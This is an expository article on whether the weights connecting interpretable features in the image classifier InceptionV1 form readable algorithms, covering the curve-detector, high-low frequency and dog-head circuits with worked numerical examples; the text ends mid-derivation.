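# Circuits Claim 2: whether the weights between interpretable features form readable algorithms

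## The claim, and how a weight between two features is read

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "beagle", through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. The training process sets millions of them, without an engineer choosing any individually. Anyone who has the network can print its weights, but working out what they mean is much harder. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to do this, much as a programmer might reverse-engineer a compiled program whose source code is lost.

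*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay from the AI company OpenAI, makes three claims about neural networks. The first is that networks consist of features, which are properties of the input such as a curve or a floppy ear, and that people can study and understand them. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

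The authors define a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of a set of features and the weights on the connections between them. Two features are connected if they are in adjacent layers. Many of the circuits they study have fewer than a dozen features, though the definition allows much larger ones.

Much of the circuits claim could hardly be false, because weights connect one layer to the next in every such network by construction. The assertion that circuits "can also be rigorously studied and understood" could be false. A network might have interpretable features and still combine them through weights that no one could make sense of, and Olah and colleagues expected a mess when they began looking. The claim holds only if someone can look at the weights and state the algorithm they carry out, in terms of curves or eyes or windows, precisely enough that an experiment could prove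 the statement wrong.

The authors called their claims "deliberately speculative". They modelled them on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. The authors saw value in stating a strong version of an idea even at the risk of being wrong. They also meant their claims partly as advice about how to study networks. The online journal Distill published the essay and its sequels as the Circuits thread, and labelled the whole series "early stage exploratory research".

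### The network and its weight maps

Nearly all the original evidence comes from one image classifier, InceptionV1. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced it under the name GoogLeNet. The network set a new state of the art in that year's ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. It has about 10,000 neurons and 22 layers with weights. The Circuits researchers started with its first five layers, conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b (3a and 3b for short), which have 1,056 neurons in total.

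InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small calculations at every position of a grid laid over the image. Each such calculation is called a "neuron" here, though engineers would call it a channel. Layer 3a has 256 neurons, each computed at all 784 positions of a 28 by 28 grid. To get its value at one position, a neuron multiplies each of the previous layer's activations in a small patch around that position by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant called the bias. A function called ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces the sum with zero if it is negative and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

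The weights between two such layers form a four-dimensional array, indexed by horizontal offset, vertical offset, earlier neuron and later neuron. For each pair of neurons, the array contains a small grid of numbers, the weight map, with one entry for each relative position. When the earlier neuron fires at a given position, it excites the later one if the entry there is positive and inhibits it if the entry is negative. ReLU activations are never negative, so the sign of the weight alone determines the direction of the effect.

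An invented example shows how much a map can contain. Suppose an earlier neuron detects short diagonal strokes, running from upper left to lower right, and that a later neuron takes input from it through this 3×3 map, with a bias of −1:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose each stroke in the patch gives an activation of 1. Three strokes along the diagonal, forming one long line, give 3 − 1 = 2, so the later neuron fires. Three strokes side by side along the top row give 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = −1, which ReLU sets to 0. Strokes at all nine positions, as in a hatched texture, give 3 − 3 − 1 = −1, so the neuron again outputs 0. The ten numbers therefore form a small algorithm that detects a diagonal line on its own but does not respond to hatching.

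### Why the neurons need names first

That reading depended on knowing that the earlier neuron detects diagonal strokes. If it detected patches of blue instead, the same nine weights would describe a detector for diagonal blue streaks. Without knowing what it detected, a reader could tell only that the later neuron responds to something arranged along a diagonal.

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a network's weights to a program's instructions and its activations to the variables. A line of code such as y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what x and y are, and a weight likewise means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what it connects. The first layer is an exception because its inputs are the red, green and blue values of pixels, so anyone can display its weights as small images. This is probably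 one reason researchers had often published first-layer weights and seldom looked at any others. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Visualizing Weights* that they knew of nobody before the Circuits project who had mapped the weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms.

The Circuits papers label neurons with pictures called feature visualizations. Each is an image optimized to activate one neuron as strongly as possible. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) describe the procedure in *Feature Visualization*. It starts from random noise, calculates how each pixel would have to change to raise the neuron's activation, changes the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats. These steps alone produce high-frequency static that activates the neuron for no visible reason, so the procedure also shifts, rotates or rescales the image a little between steps. Only patterns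 that still activate the neuron after these changes build up. Voss and colleagues call these pictures automatic variable names, and put them at the ends of each weight map in place of an index like "mixed3b 342".

A feature's name can be misleading. One neuron in layer mixed4a has a feature visualization that looks like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. But when Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimized for several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes, and the neuron turned out to respond mostly to fur texture. The photographs that activated it included one of a spoon with roughly the texture and color of dog fur.

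Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, found a deeper problem. They fed InceptionV1 the feature visualizations of its output neurons, one per class, and compared the activations in each layer with those produced by real photographs of the same class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the two sets of activations were about as dissimilar as those from photographs of unrelated classes. The study tested only last-layer neurons, which a visualization can activate through unusual paths across the whole network, so the result probably applies less to a curve detector a few layers from the pixels. Their advice to use feature visualization to explore but never to confirm, and always alongside real images, seems right for early layers too.

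There is some risk of circularity here, because Olah and colleagues use the neurons' names to read the weights and then cite the weights as evidence that the names are right. But they also have four kinds of evidence about a neuron that don't involve weights: its feature visualization, the photographs that excite it most, its response to rotated versions of those photographs, and its response to test images drawn for the purpose. A label based on this evidence can be checked against the weights.

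Some features do not sit in a single neuron, since a network can spread one across several neurons that also do other jobs (superposition, in the authors' term). The glossary of *Zoom In* covers this case with a formula. Let W be the matrix of weights, with a row for each earlier neuron and a column for each later one. Let n₁ list how much of each earlier neuron goes into the first feature, and n₂ do the same for the second feature in the later layer. The weight between the two features is then

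$$n_1 W n_2^{T}$$

If both features are single neurons, the formula gives one entry of W. If the earlier feature lies half on each of two neurons, whose weights to some later neuron are 0.8 and −0.4, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, a mild excitation that couldn't be predicted from either weight alone. A convolutional layer has one matrix W per relative position, so the result is again a weight map. The formula ignores the later layer's ReLU, which acts on individual neurons, not mixtures of them. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies this definition to the same network, but replaces neurons with features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set.

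### Expanded weights and the ignored ReLU

Many of the weight maps in the Circuits articles show weights that the network does not store. For example, the curve detectors in 3b belong to a two-stage branch of the layer. According to Szegedy and colleagues' architecture table, a 1×1 convolution first reduces the 256 neurons of 3a to 32, and a 5×5 convolution then computes 96 neurons of 3b from those 32. This bottleneck saves computation but makes the weights harder to interpret, because the bottleneck neurons have to represent so much that they often respond to several unrelated things and nobody can give them a sensible name.

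Olah and colleagues skip the bottleneck by multiplying the two sets of weights together and treating the product, the expanded weights, as if it connected 3a to 3b directly. This gives a 5×5 map for every pair of neurons, or 614,400 numbers computed from about 85,000 stored ones. They acknowledge that the multiplication ignores the ReLU after the bottleneck.

Another invented case shows the error this can cause. A bottleneck neuron computes a − b, where a and b are the activations of two earlier neurons, applies ReLU, and passes the result to a later neuron with a weight of 1. When a = 2 and b = 1, the later neuron receives 1, which matches the expanded weights. When a = 1 and b = 2, ReLU turns the sum of −1 into 0, but the expanded weights still give −1. In the expanded weights, b inhibits the later neuron more and more as it grows, but in the network it can only cancel a.

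Voss and colleagues give real examples of expanded weights both clarifying and hiding a connection. Neuron 208 of 3b detects black-and-white image centers, and its direct inputs are several neurons that distinguish black-and-white from color. Expanding the weights one layer further back shows that these inputs together test for the absence of color in the middle. Neuron 345 of 3b detects object boundaries, partly through neurons that fire when fine texture lies on one side and smooth surface on the other. Some of these neurons respond to texture on one side, some on the opposite side. A texture neuron two layers back strongly excites and strongly inhibits them, depending on position. In the expanded weights the two effects cancel, so the map is nearly blank even though the connection matters a good deal.

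For such cases, Voss and colleagues suggest measuring the influence on a particular image, or finding the largest influence that any image could produce. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, instead change the network. Their layers multiply two linear functions of the input together and have no ReLU or similar step, so an analysis of the weights doesn't have to ignore one. This helps only with networks built this way, which InceptionV1 is not.

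It is also hard to choose which weights to look at. Voss and colleagues generally take the largest, and admit that they do not know how much the many small ones matter. Later work gives some reason to doubt the large ones too. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) multiplied out the weights of a one-layer text model and measured how each product affected the model's predictions. The largest weight from the word fragment "IN" to any possible next fragment was to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight was a side effect of squeezing many connections through a narrow channel, and whenever it had any effect it made predictions slightly worse. In other cases the largest weights were the useful ones, so size is still an imperfect guide to which weights matter.

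Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, found the same problem in vision transformers, a newer type of image model. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using nameable features, ranked those features by the weights between them, and disabled the top ten for each class. In the image model CLIP, accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.48. When they instead ranked the features after multiplying each weight by how often its two features fire together, accuracy fell to 0.22. None of these measurements comes from InceptionV1, but its bottlenecks are similar narrow channels, so the caution plausibly applies to its expanded weights.

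### Testing a reading

Olah and colleagues base three of their seven arguments that their curve detectors are real on circuits, and they offer these three as general tools for any feature. One concerns how a feature is built. If a neuron detects curves, its incoming weights should implement a way of detecting curves and show no sign of a second, unrelated cause of firing. Olah and colleagues concede that they do not understand the role of many smaller weights. Another argument concerns how the feature is used. Later neurons that take strong input from a curve detector should be ones for which curves matter, such as detectors of circles and spirals. The third is that someone who understands the algorithm should be able to set all the weights by hand and get a similar detector, as Olah and colleagues did for curves.

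These kinds of evidence differ in strength. People who already believe that a neuron detects curves may be generous when they judge whether its inputs and outputs look right for curves. A hand-built copy is harder to fool oneself about, because one can test whether it responds to curves. Success proves only that the algorithm is sufficient, not whether the trained network relies on anything else.

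Under the authors' standard for falsifiability, which addresses that gap, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited. In the invented stroke example, suppose someone sets the six negative weights to zero. The reading above predicts that the neuron will still fire for the diagonal line and still not fire for the top row (1 − 1 = 0), but will now fire for hatching, where the sum rises from −1 to 2. Anyone could make that edit, and if the neuron still did not fire for hatching, that would refute the reading.

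In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a 2020 talk, Olah reported that removing a neuron that detects a head and neck facing right from InceptionV1 caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. Deleting a whole neuron is likely to cause some damage, so the result is useful as a test only if the network still classified animals facing left correctly.

Olah and colleagues point out that for very small circuits, such predictions can be checked by mathematical proof. They acknowledge that a claim about a circuit covers far less than a claim about the whole model's behavior, but they thought that with enough effort, claims about the model's behavior could be broken down into claims about circuits.

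## The curve-detector circuit and its reimplementation by hand

Ten neurons in layer 3b of InceptionV1 detect curves. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation, so one fires for the top of a circle and another for its left side. The Circuits researchers expected to understand these neurons in a week but spent months on them. Curves suit this kind of work because researchers can draw as many as they need for an experiment. The neurons are also early in the network, so the researchers could trace every connection back to the image.

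### What the ten neurons respond to

In the most direct test, the researchers rendered curves of many orientations and radii and recorded how strongly each neuron responded. Some of these drawings drove a neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average response to ImageNet photographs. Each neuron fired only for curves near a particular orientation, but it responded to a wide range of radii, and changes in color or brightness made little difference.

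The neurons respond more strongly to curves than to other shapes with the right orientation, though the difference is a matter of degree. Straight edges excite them weakly in a narrow band of orientations, which isn't surprising, since a straight line is a curve of infinite radius. The researchers also drew corners made of two straight arms. A neuron responded weakly when either arm lay along the tangent of its preferred curve, and most strongly when the corner as a whole came closest to that curve. The response grew as the researchers rounded the corner into an arc.

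To check that all ten neurons detect the same thing at different angles, the researchers rotated photographs that excited one of them. As a photograph turned, that neuron's response fell along a roughly bell-shaped curve, and the neuron with the next orientation began to fire.

Two wide ranges of orientation have no neuron of their own. Some "double curve" detectors, which respond to two different orientations, help fill these gaps. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors in the gaps. The neurons are also brittle, since barely visible changes in the orientation or curvature of a drawn curve could move a response by several standard deviations.

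### From edges to curves, layer by layer

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, traced how earlier neurons build the ten curve detectors in layer 3b. In outline, Gabor filters combine into proto-lines, proto-lines into lines and early curves, and those into full curves.

A Gabor filter responds to a short edge or stripe at one orientation. Most neurons in the first layer, conv2d0, are either Gabor filters or detectors of contrast between two colors. A single Gabor filter misses an edge whose dark and light sides are the wrong way round. But these filters almost always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other, and neurons in conv2d1 add the two outputs together. If the weighted sum for one filter is s, the sum for its partner is −s. Leaving biases aside, the total after ReLU is

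$$\max(0, s) + \max(0, -s) = |s|$$

The neuron in conv2d1 therefore responds to the edge whichever side is dark. It also adds up several filters of similar orientation, which makes it less sensitive to the edge's exact position.

Layer conv2d1 has only one weight for each pair of neurons, so it cannot arrange edges in space. Layer conv2d2 can, because it has 3×3 weight maps. About a quarter of its neurons respond more strongly to one longer line than to a striped patch, and a few others combine short edges to detect tiny curves. These first shape detectors are crude, and a tiny-curve neuron still fires moderately for a straight edge tangent to its curve. Layer 3a has better line and curve detectors.

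Color also feeds into the circuit. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes line detectors that take input from the color-contrast neurons. Whatever the particular colors, a change of color across the line excites the detector, and a change along the line inhibits it.

At each stage of shape-building, a family has positive weights along the tangent of the shape it helps to build. Suppose a neuron prefers a curve that runs in direction θ(p) at each point p on the curve. A line detector of orientation φ then has positive weights at the points where φ is close to θ(p), and weights near zero or negative everywhere else.

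An early curve detector in 3a fits along the entire curve of a full detector in 3b that has the same orientation. The 5×5 map of expanded weights between two such neurons therefore shows an arc of positive weights surrounded by zeros and small negative weights. Olah and colleagues describe the later neuron as looking for a "tangent curve" at each point. If the two orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the arc where the two curves align better. Early detectors with the opposing orientation have negative weights along the whole arc.

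A made-up example shows why that inhibition is useful. Suppose a neuron detects arches from three inputs, each with a weight of 1: a rising line at the left, a flat line at the top and a falling line at the right. Its bias is −1.5. An arch that activates each line detector at 1 gives 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, so the neuron fires. A flat line through the top point activates only one detector, which gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the neuron does not fire.

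Doubling the contrast raises each line detector's activation to 2. The flat line then gives 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the neuron fires weakly, much as real curve detectors do for straight edges. A cup-shaped curve that touches the same point from above is also flat there, so it gives 0.5 too, although it is the opposite of an arch. A more negative bias would stop the neuron from firing for the cup, but also for faint arches. An inhibitory weight of −1 from an early cup detector works better, because the cup then gives 2 − 2 − 1.5 = −1.5 and the inhibition grows with the contrast.

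Something like this probably happens in InceptionV1. The early curve detectors in conv2d2 and 3a respond weakly to curves rotated 180 degrees from the ones they detect. In 3b this response is gone, and curves pointing the wrong way push a neuron further below its firing threshold than any other images do.

Curve detectors also respond a little to short lines that stick out from the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb, and there is still no agreed explanation for this. The researchers suggested that the network might have learned it from wheels and clock faces, whose rims carry such marks, or that it might be a side effect of how edge detectors in the first layers inhibit one another. They did not strongly favor any explanation.

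### How one circuit stands for ten

Nobody had to work through this reading ten times, because the weights behind each curve detector are approximately a rotated copy of the weights behind the others. This is rotational equivariance. In mathematics, a function f is equivariant to a transformation g if

$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

Here x is an image patch, f(x) is the list of ten curve responses, and g is a rotation, which turns the image on the left and moves the ten responses along the list on the right. If the detectors were evenly spaced, turning the image by 36 degrees would shift every response by one place.

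The weights have a matching symmetry. Replacing both neurons in a connection with the next rotated members of their families leaves the weight between them the same, except that the weight map also rotates. Olah and colleagues illustrate this with four curve detectors 90 degrees apart. Each receives excitation from the early curve detector in its own orientation and inhibition from the opposite one, and the arc in the weight map rotates from one detector to the next.

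The families of lines and early curves in earlier layers repeat in the same way, which further reduces what a person has to understand. A rough estimate is that equivariance cuts the total for the curve circuit by a factor of 50. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, so that would leave about a thousand numbers, which a patient person could go through.

The symmetry is only approximate, however. Olah and colleagues chose their four detectors for clean weights and even spacing, and they warn that one member of a family may have slightly different wiring or a small exception. The gaps in the orientations of the ten curve detectors are one visible irregularity. Someone who examines one detector and assumes the other nine are the same could miss how they differ.

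Olah and colleagues also used equivariance to predict that, if the rotated families in InceptionV1 are real, a network built to have rotated copies of neurons should learn similar ones. They trained a new network on ImageNet in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. It learned curve detectors and counterparts of several other families in 3b. Its accuracy was "abysmal" because nobody had tuned it, but this matters little for a test of which features form.

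In 2020 it was unclear why ordinary training would produce such symmetry. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial explanation. It proves that if a network as a whole is equivariant, some choice of weights that computes the same function makes every layer equivariant too. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to InceptionV1, though. Its proof needs the weights to be identifiable, meaning roughly that two sets of weights compute the same function only if one is a relabeling or rescaling of the other. Mathematicians have proved this for several activation functions, but it remains an open problem for ReLU, which InceptionV1 uses. InceptionV1 also learned from photographs in which most things are the right way up, so there is no reason to expect the whole network to be exactly equivariant to rotation.

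### The handwritten network

The most striking evidence for the reading is that Olah used it to build curve detectors without any training. He wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of an empty network, covering hundreds of neurons over five layers. The program set the weights for Gabor filters, then the weights that turn them into lines, and so on up to curves. Cammarata later expanded the network for *Curve Circuits*, which calls it an "artificial artificial neural network".

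Cammarata and colleagues then showed the same drawn curves to the handwritten neurons and to the ones in InceptionV1. The handwritten neurons' responses approximated those of the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, a philosophical study of explanation in AI, reports that the researchers also compared the neurons using feature visualization, and that the two sets closely resembled each other.

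The match is imperfect because InceptionV1's curve detectors respond to curves in almost any color or texture, and the handwritten ones do not. A drawn curve on a plain background is also about the easiest case to detect. Clear curves are rare in photographs, where a detector has to pick them out from fur, shadows and clutter.

Olah called the result a "clean room reimplementation", a term from software engineering. In that practice, one team studies a program and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the code builds a new program from it. Olah set the weights without looking at the original network, but he had also made the first interpretations of how lines and edges build the curve neurons. The Python program still had to specify every weight, so he could not rely on a vague description such as "combines lines into curves" for any step.

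Rabiza concludes from the resemblance that the researchers' breakdown of the circuit is accurate. That goes too far, because the rebuild shows only that the algorithm suffices for drawn curves, and other algorithms would too. A network that compared each patch of pixels with stored pictures of arcs could produce much the same responses to the same drawings without first detecting lines or early curves. A competent engineer who had never seen InceptionV1 might well have thought of assembling curves from edges.

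The evidence that InceptionV1 itself works this way has to come from its own weights, and that evidence is fairly good. The trained network contains both the arcs of positive weights and the inhibition from opposing curves. The handwritten version shows that these parts together make a curve detector, which someone looking at weight maps one at a time could easily get wrong. But it lacks InceptionV1's robustness, which is direct evidence that InceptionV1 does something the handwritten version leaves out. The color-contrast inputs to the line detectors are one plausible explanation, and the many small unexplained weights may be another.

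A stronger test would put the handwritten neurons into InceptionV1 in place of the natural ten and measure how well the whole network still classifies photographs. It would need a control in which the ten curve neurons are switched off. If accuracy barely falls without them, good accuracy with the replacements would be little evidence that the replacements work. Some later descriptions report that the team made this swap and mostly recovered the original performance, but they give no figure. Olah's slides and Rabiza's account report only comparisons between the two sets of neurons, so the swap is best treated as unconfirmed.

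Even a successful swap would show only that the rest of the network can work with the simpler algorithm. Testing whether the natural neurons depend on anything else would require editing the trained weights directly. For example, someone could keep the connections that the interpretation explains, set all the others to zero, and check whether the neurons still detect curves in photographs.

### A similar circuit in vision transformers

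*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a curve circuit in a vision transformer. This kind of network cuts an image into square patches and passes information between them through a mechanism called attention, instead of sliding small weight maps across the image as InceptionV1 does. Its individual neurons are harder to interpret than InceptionV1's, so the study used sparse autoencoders to extract features from every layer. Several features in an early layer were curve detectors. Each responded to curves at a particular angle, and together they covered the full circle.

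The researchers then traced how the network computes a feature that detects the upper half of a curve. Color-contrast features feed line detectors, which feed a simple curve detector. The line and curve detectors together feed the target feature. This order is close to the one in InceptionV1.

The method differs from reading weights, though. For an upstream feature u and a downstream feature d, the study scores the connection as

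$$I(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \; \nabla_u d \; (u - u')$$

where m is the activation of the target feature and u′ is the median activation of u across the dataset. The two gradients measure how sensitive m is to d, and d to u. The score therefore estimates how much the target's activation owes, by way of d, to u being different from its usual value on this image. The procedure starts from the target and works backward, keeping the highest-scoring features in each layer.

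The researchers validated this procedure on circuits for whole classes, such as "Granny Smith", using 1,500 ImageNet photographs. In the standard vision transformer, the selected features accounted for 94% of the model's preference for the class, averaged over circuits of different sizes, compared with 30% for randomly selected features. Switching off the selected features in one layer reduced the activations of the selected features in later layers by 55% on average, compared with 36% for random circuits. The gap is much smaller in this second test, which is the one that bears on whether the connections between features are right.

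This is encouraging but limited evidence that the InceptionV1 circuit replicates, because it rests on one worked example and the people who labeled the features already knew what had been found in InceptionV1. The method also pools its scores over all the patches of an image, which discards the positions at which lines excite a curve detector. The tangent rule concerns those positions, so the study cannot confirm or refute it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* also acknowledges that its gradients capture the attention and feed-forward modules only indirectly and do not explain what they do. Those modules hold most of a transformer's weights, so nobody has yet read a curve-detection algorithm off the weights of a vision transformer as the Circuits researchers did for InceptionV1.

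## The high-low frequency, dog-head and car circuits

Most people would expect an image classifier to contain curve detectors, so reading their circuits doesn't show that the circuits of less obvious features can be read too. Olah and colleagues offered high-low frequency detectors as a harder case, and said that these neurons had confused them at first. *Zoom In* used the detectors as evidence for its first claim, about features, and its third, about recurrence across networks, but not for its second, about circuits. In January 2021, ten months after *Zoom In*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues described the detectors' circuit in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*. *Zoom In* also describes the dog-head and car circuits, which lie deeper in the network, but more briefly than the curve circuits.

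### A detector for changes in texture

Layer 3a contains 15 high-low frequency detectors. Each responds when one side of its patch of the image has a fine, busy pattern, where brightness varies rapidly (high spatial frequency), and the other side is smooth or blurry (low spatial frequency). The photographs that most excite one of these neurons often show a sharply focused object against a blurred background, such as the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. The same neuron also fires for the text of a watermark, and for the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen. It therefore detects the change in texture, whether or not an object ends there.

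Schubert and colleagues also generated artificial patterns in which they varied the orientation of the boundary and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each detector fired for a limited range of orientations, and together the detectors covered the full circle, as the curve detectors roughly do.

There are at least two ways to build such a detector. Earlier neurons might already respond to texture changes in a particular direction, and the detector could combine several of them. Or earlier neurons might respond to fine or smooth texture in any direction, and the detector could get its direction by weighting these inputs differently at different positions. The two designs would produce much the same responses from different weights.

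The weights support the second design. Neuron 110 of 3a gets most of its strong inputs from two groups of neurons in conv2d2. Neurons in one group excite it from the left side of the patch and inhibit it from the right, and neurons in the other group do the opposite. The other detectors show the same split at different angles. Surprisingly, the same two groups feed all the detectors. One group seems to respond to fine textures and the other to smooth ones.

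### Factoring the weights

Someone who sorts neurons by eye can easily find the groups they hope to find, so Schubert and colleagues also used non-negative matrix factorization. This method approximates a large table of numbers as a sum of a few simple patterns. Here the table holds the weights into the detectors, with a row for each earlier neuron and a column for each position in a weight map. For a single detector and two patterns, the approximation is

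$$W_c(p) \approx h_c\,H(p) + l_c\,L(p)$$

where W_c(p) is the weight from earlier neuron c at position p. The numbers h_c and l_c measure how strongly neuron c belongs to each group, and cannot be negative. H and L are weight maps that all members of a group share, and their entries can have either sign. With several detectors, the group memberships stay the same and each detector gets its own pair of maps.

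The method recovered a high-frequency factor and a low-frequency factor, each a mixture of neurons. In the high-frequency factor, the five largest memberships run from 0.93 down to 0.55. Schubert and colleagues tested the factors on images that each had a single frequency, at various rotations. One factor responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, and rotation had little effect on either.

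Finding two factors is weaker evidence than it looks. The two maps are almost mirror images in sign, so L is close to −H and the formula reduces to approximately (h_c − l_c)H(p). A method that allowed negative memberships could have described nearly the same weights with a single pattern, "fine minus smooth". Banning negative memberships will produce two groups for any detector in which one set of inputs opposes another. The test images support the further claim that one group responds to fine textures in general and the other to smooth ones, which the ban doesn't guarantee.

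Schubert and colleagues also caution that the factors may look so clean in InceptionV1 partly because the expanded weights they factored pass through a bottleneck. The bottleneck already forces many connections to share a few patterns.

A simplified example shows how the two factors work together. Suppose the high-frequency factor feeds a detector through the map H, and the low-frequency factor feeds it through the reverse, L:

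$$H=\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1\\ 2 & 0 & -2\\ 1 & 0 & -1\end{pmatrix}\qquad L=\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 1\\ -2 & 0 & 2\\ -1 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Each factor's activation is 1 where its texture is present and 0 elsewhere, and the bias is zero. With fine texture on the left and smooth texture on the right, the high-frequency factor contributes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 from the left column, and the low-frequency factor contributes another 4 from the right, for a total of +8. Swapping the sides gives −8, which ReLU turns into 0. Fine texture everywhere gives 4 − 4 = 0. Fine texture above and smooth texture below also gives 0, because the left and right weights cancel in every row, so the network needs other detectors for horizontal boundaries.

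The 1-2-1 pattern comes from the real weights, which show something like it in each column. Schubert and colleagues say it resembles the Sobel filter, a standard image-processing tool that finds edges by comparing brightness on two sides of a point. A high-low frequency detector makes roughly the same comparison, but of texture instead of brightness.

Neuron 181 of conv2d2 fits this scheme less neatly than the other inputs. It already detects a contrast between textures, so it has a direction of its own. If the network used it to detect that contrast, its weights to neuron 70 of 3a should form a solid positive stripe down the middle, where the boundary lies. Instead, they follow the pattern of the high-frequency factor, perhaps with a slight positive bias. Schubert and colleagues suggest that neuron 181 may respond more strongly to high frequencies. If so, its label is correct but does not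 explain what it contributes to this circuit.

### What the next layer does with texture changes

Schubert and colleagues ranked the neurons of 3b by the overall strength of their weights from the 15 detectors. Eight of the top 20 help to detect boundaries, mostly between objects. Others detect bumps, hourglass shapes or textures. Boundary detection is plausibly the largest single use, but the article's claim that it is by far the main one seems a little strong, since 12 of the top 20 neurons do something else.

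Which side of an edge is in focus usually doesn't matter for detecting a boundary, and the weights reflect this. Neuron 345 of 3b, which detects vertical boundaries, gets strong excitation both from high-low frequency detectors that respond to fine texture on the left and from those that respond to it on the right. In the simplified example, one detector outputs 8 for a given picture while the mirror-image detector outputs 0. Swapping the textures swaps the two outputs, so their sum stays at 8. The network combines opposite Gabor filters in the same way three layers earlier, in conv2d1.

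Negative weights are also useful here, because a texture-change detector can inhibit a neuron where the neuron's preferred object should continue unbroken. For example, neuron 314 of 3b, which detects double boundaries, has excitatory weights at the angles where a boundary should be and inhibitory weights where the surface should continue.

### The same detectors in other networks and in mice

Schubert and colleagues found similar detectors in three other image classifiers, AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. They also factored the weights behind the detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. In each network they got one high-frequency and one low-frequency factor, with nearly opposite maps. Some of these networks lack the bottleneck, so the bottleneck can't fully explain the clean factors in InceptionV1. The factoring is also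 better evidence for recurring circuits than a list of similar-looking neurons would be, because it compares the weights behind the neurons.

Entezari and Bair (2019) had independently found such neurons in AlexNet, in *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*. They started from reports that some neurons in the visual cortex of macaques prefer blurred shapes to sharp ones, and looked for the same preference in the network. They inspected the photograph patches that most excited or suppressed each of the 256 neurons in its second layer, and judged that 36 of these neurons mainly detected boundaries between sharp and blurred regions. They predicted that similar cells could exist in the visual cortex.

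Olah and colleagues had hoped for this kind of prediction. They wrote that if biologists found a feature that had first been discovered in an artificial network, it would be extremely strong evidence that features are universal. They added that some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, found something close to it. They recorded neurons in the first visual area of the cortex while mice viewed 5,100 photographs, and trained a neural network to predict each neuron's response. For each neuron, they used the network to generate 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible but were still predicted to excite it strongly. Then they showed these images to the same mice to check the predictions.

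In many neurons, one part of the field of view responded to almost any crop of a certain texture, while the other part responded only to one fixed pattern. In 76.5% of neurons, the texture part preferred higher frequencies than the fixed part. The researchers also filled bird outlines and their backgrounds with striped patterns, and used the model to predict which pictures each neuron would prefer. For 39.2% of neurons, the best picture had a boundary defined only by a difference in frequency.

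Ding and colleagues write that this property "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors. They were not looking for such detectors or testing the prediction, which arguably makes the resemblance more persuasive. But the match is partial, because the low-frequency side of a mouse neuron requires a particular pattern, whereas the low-frequency factor in InceptionV1 responds to smooth texture fairly generally. The study is also evidence only for the feature. For the biological counterpart of the circuit, the inputs to these mouse neurons would have to come in a fine group and a smooth group with opposite spatial arrangements, which nobody has shown.

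### Left-facing and right-facing dogs

About a hundred of the classes in ImageNet are breeds of dog, so InceptionV1 has many neurons for parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues describe a circuit across four layers that detects a dog's head whichever way it faces. For three layers the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which inhibit each other at each step. Finally, some neurons are excited by both pathways and respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

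The researchers were surprised that training had produced the dog-head circuit, because a neuron could detect heads facing either way more crudely, by responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout regardless of their positions. The weight maps show that the network uses position. The neurons for a head with a neck take input from the head detector only on the side where the head should be. At the union step, the regions of excitation for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the center in different directions, so the snout ends up in the same place in both cases.

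Mutual inhibition has a side effect that a small invented example makes clear. Let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head. If each pathway subtracts the other's evidence and applies ReLU, the union neuron receives

$$\max(0,\,l-r)+\max(0,\,r-l)=|l-r|$$

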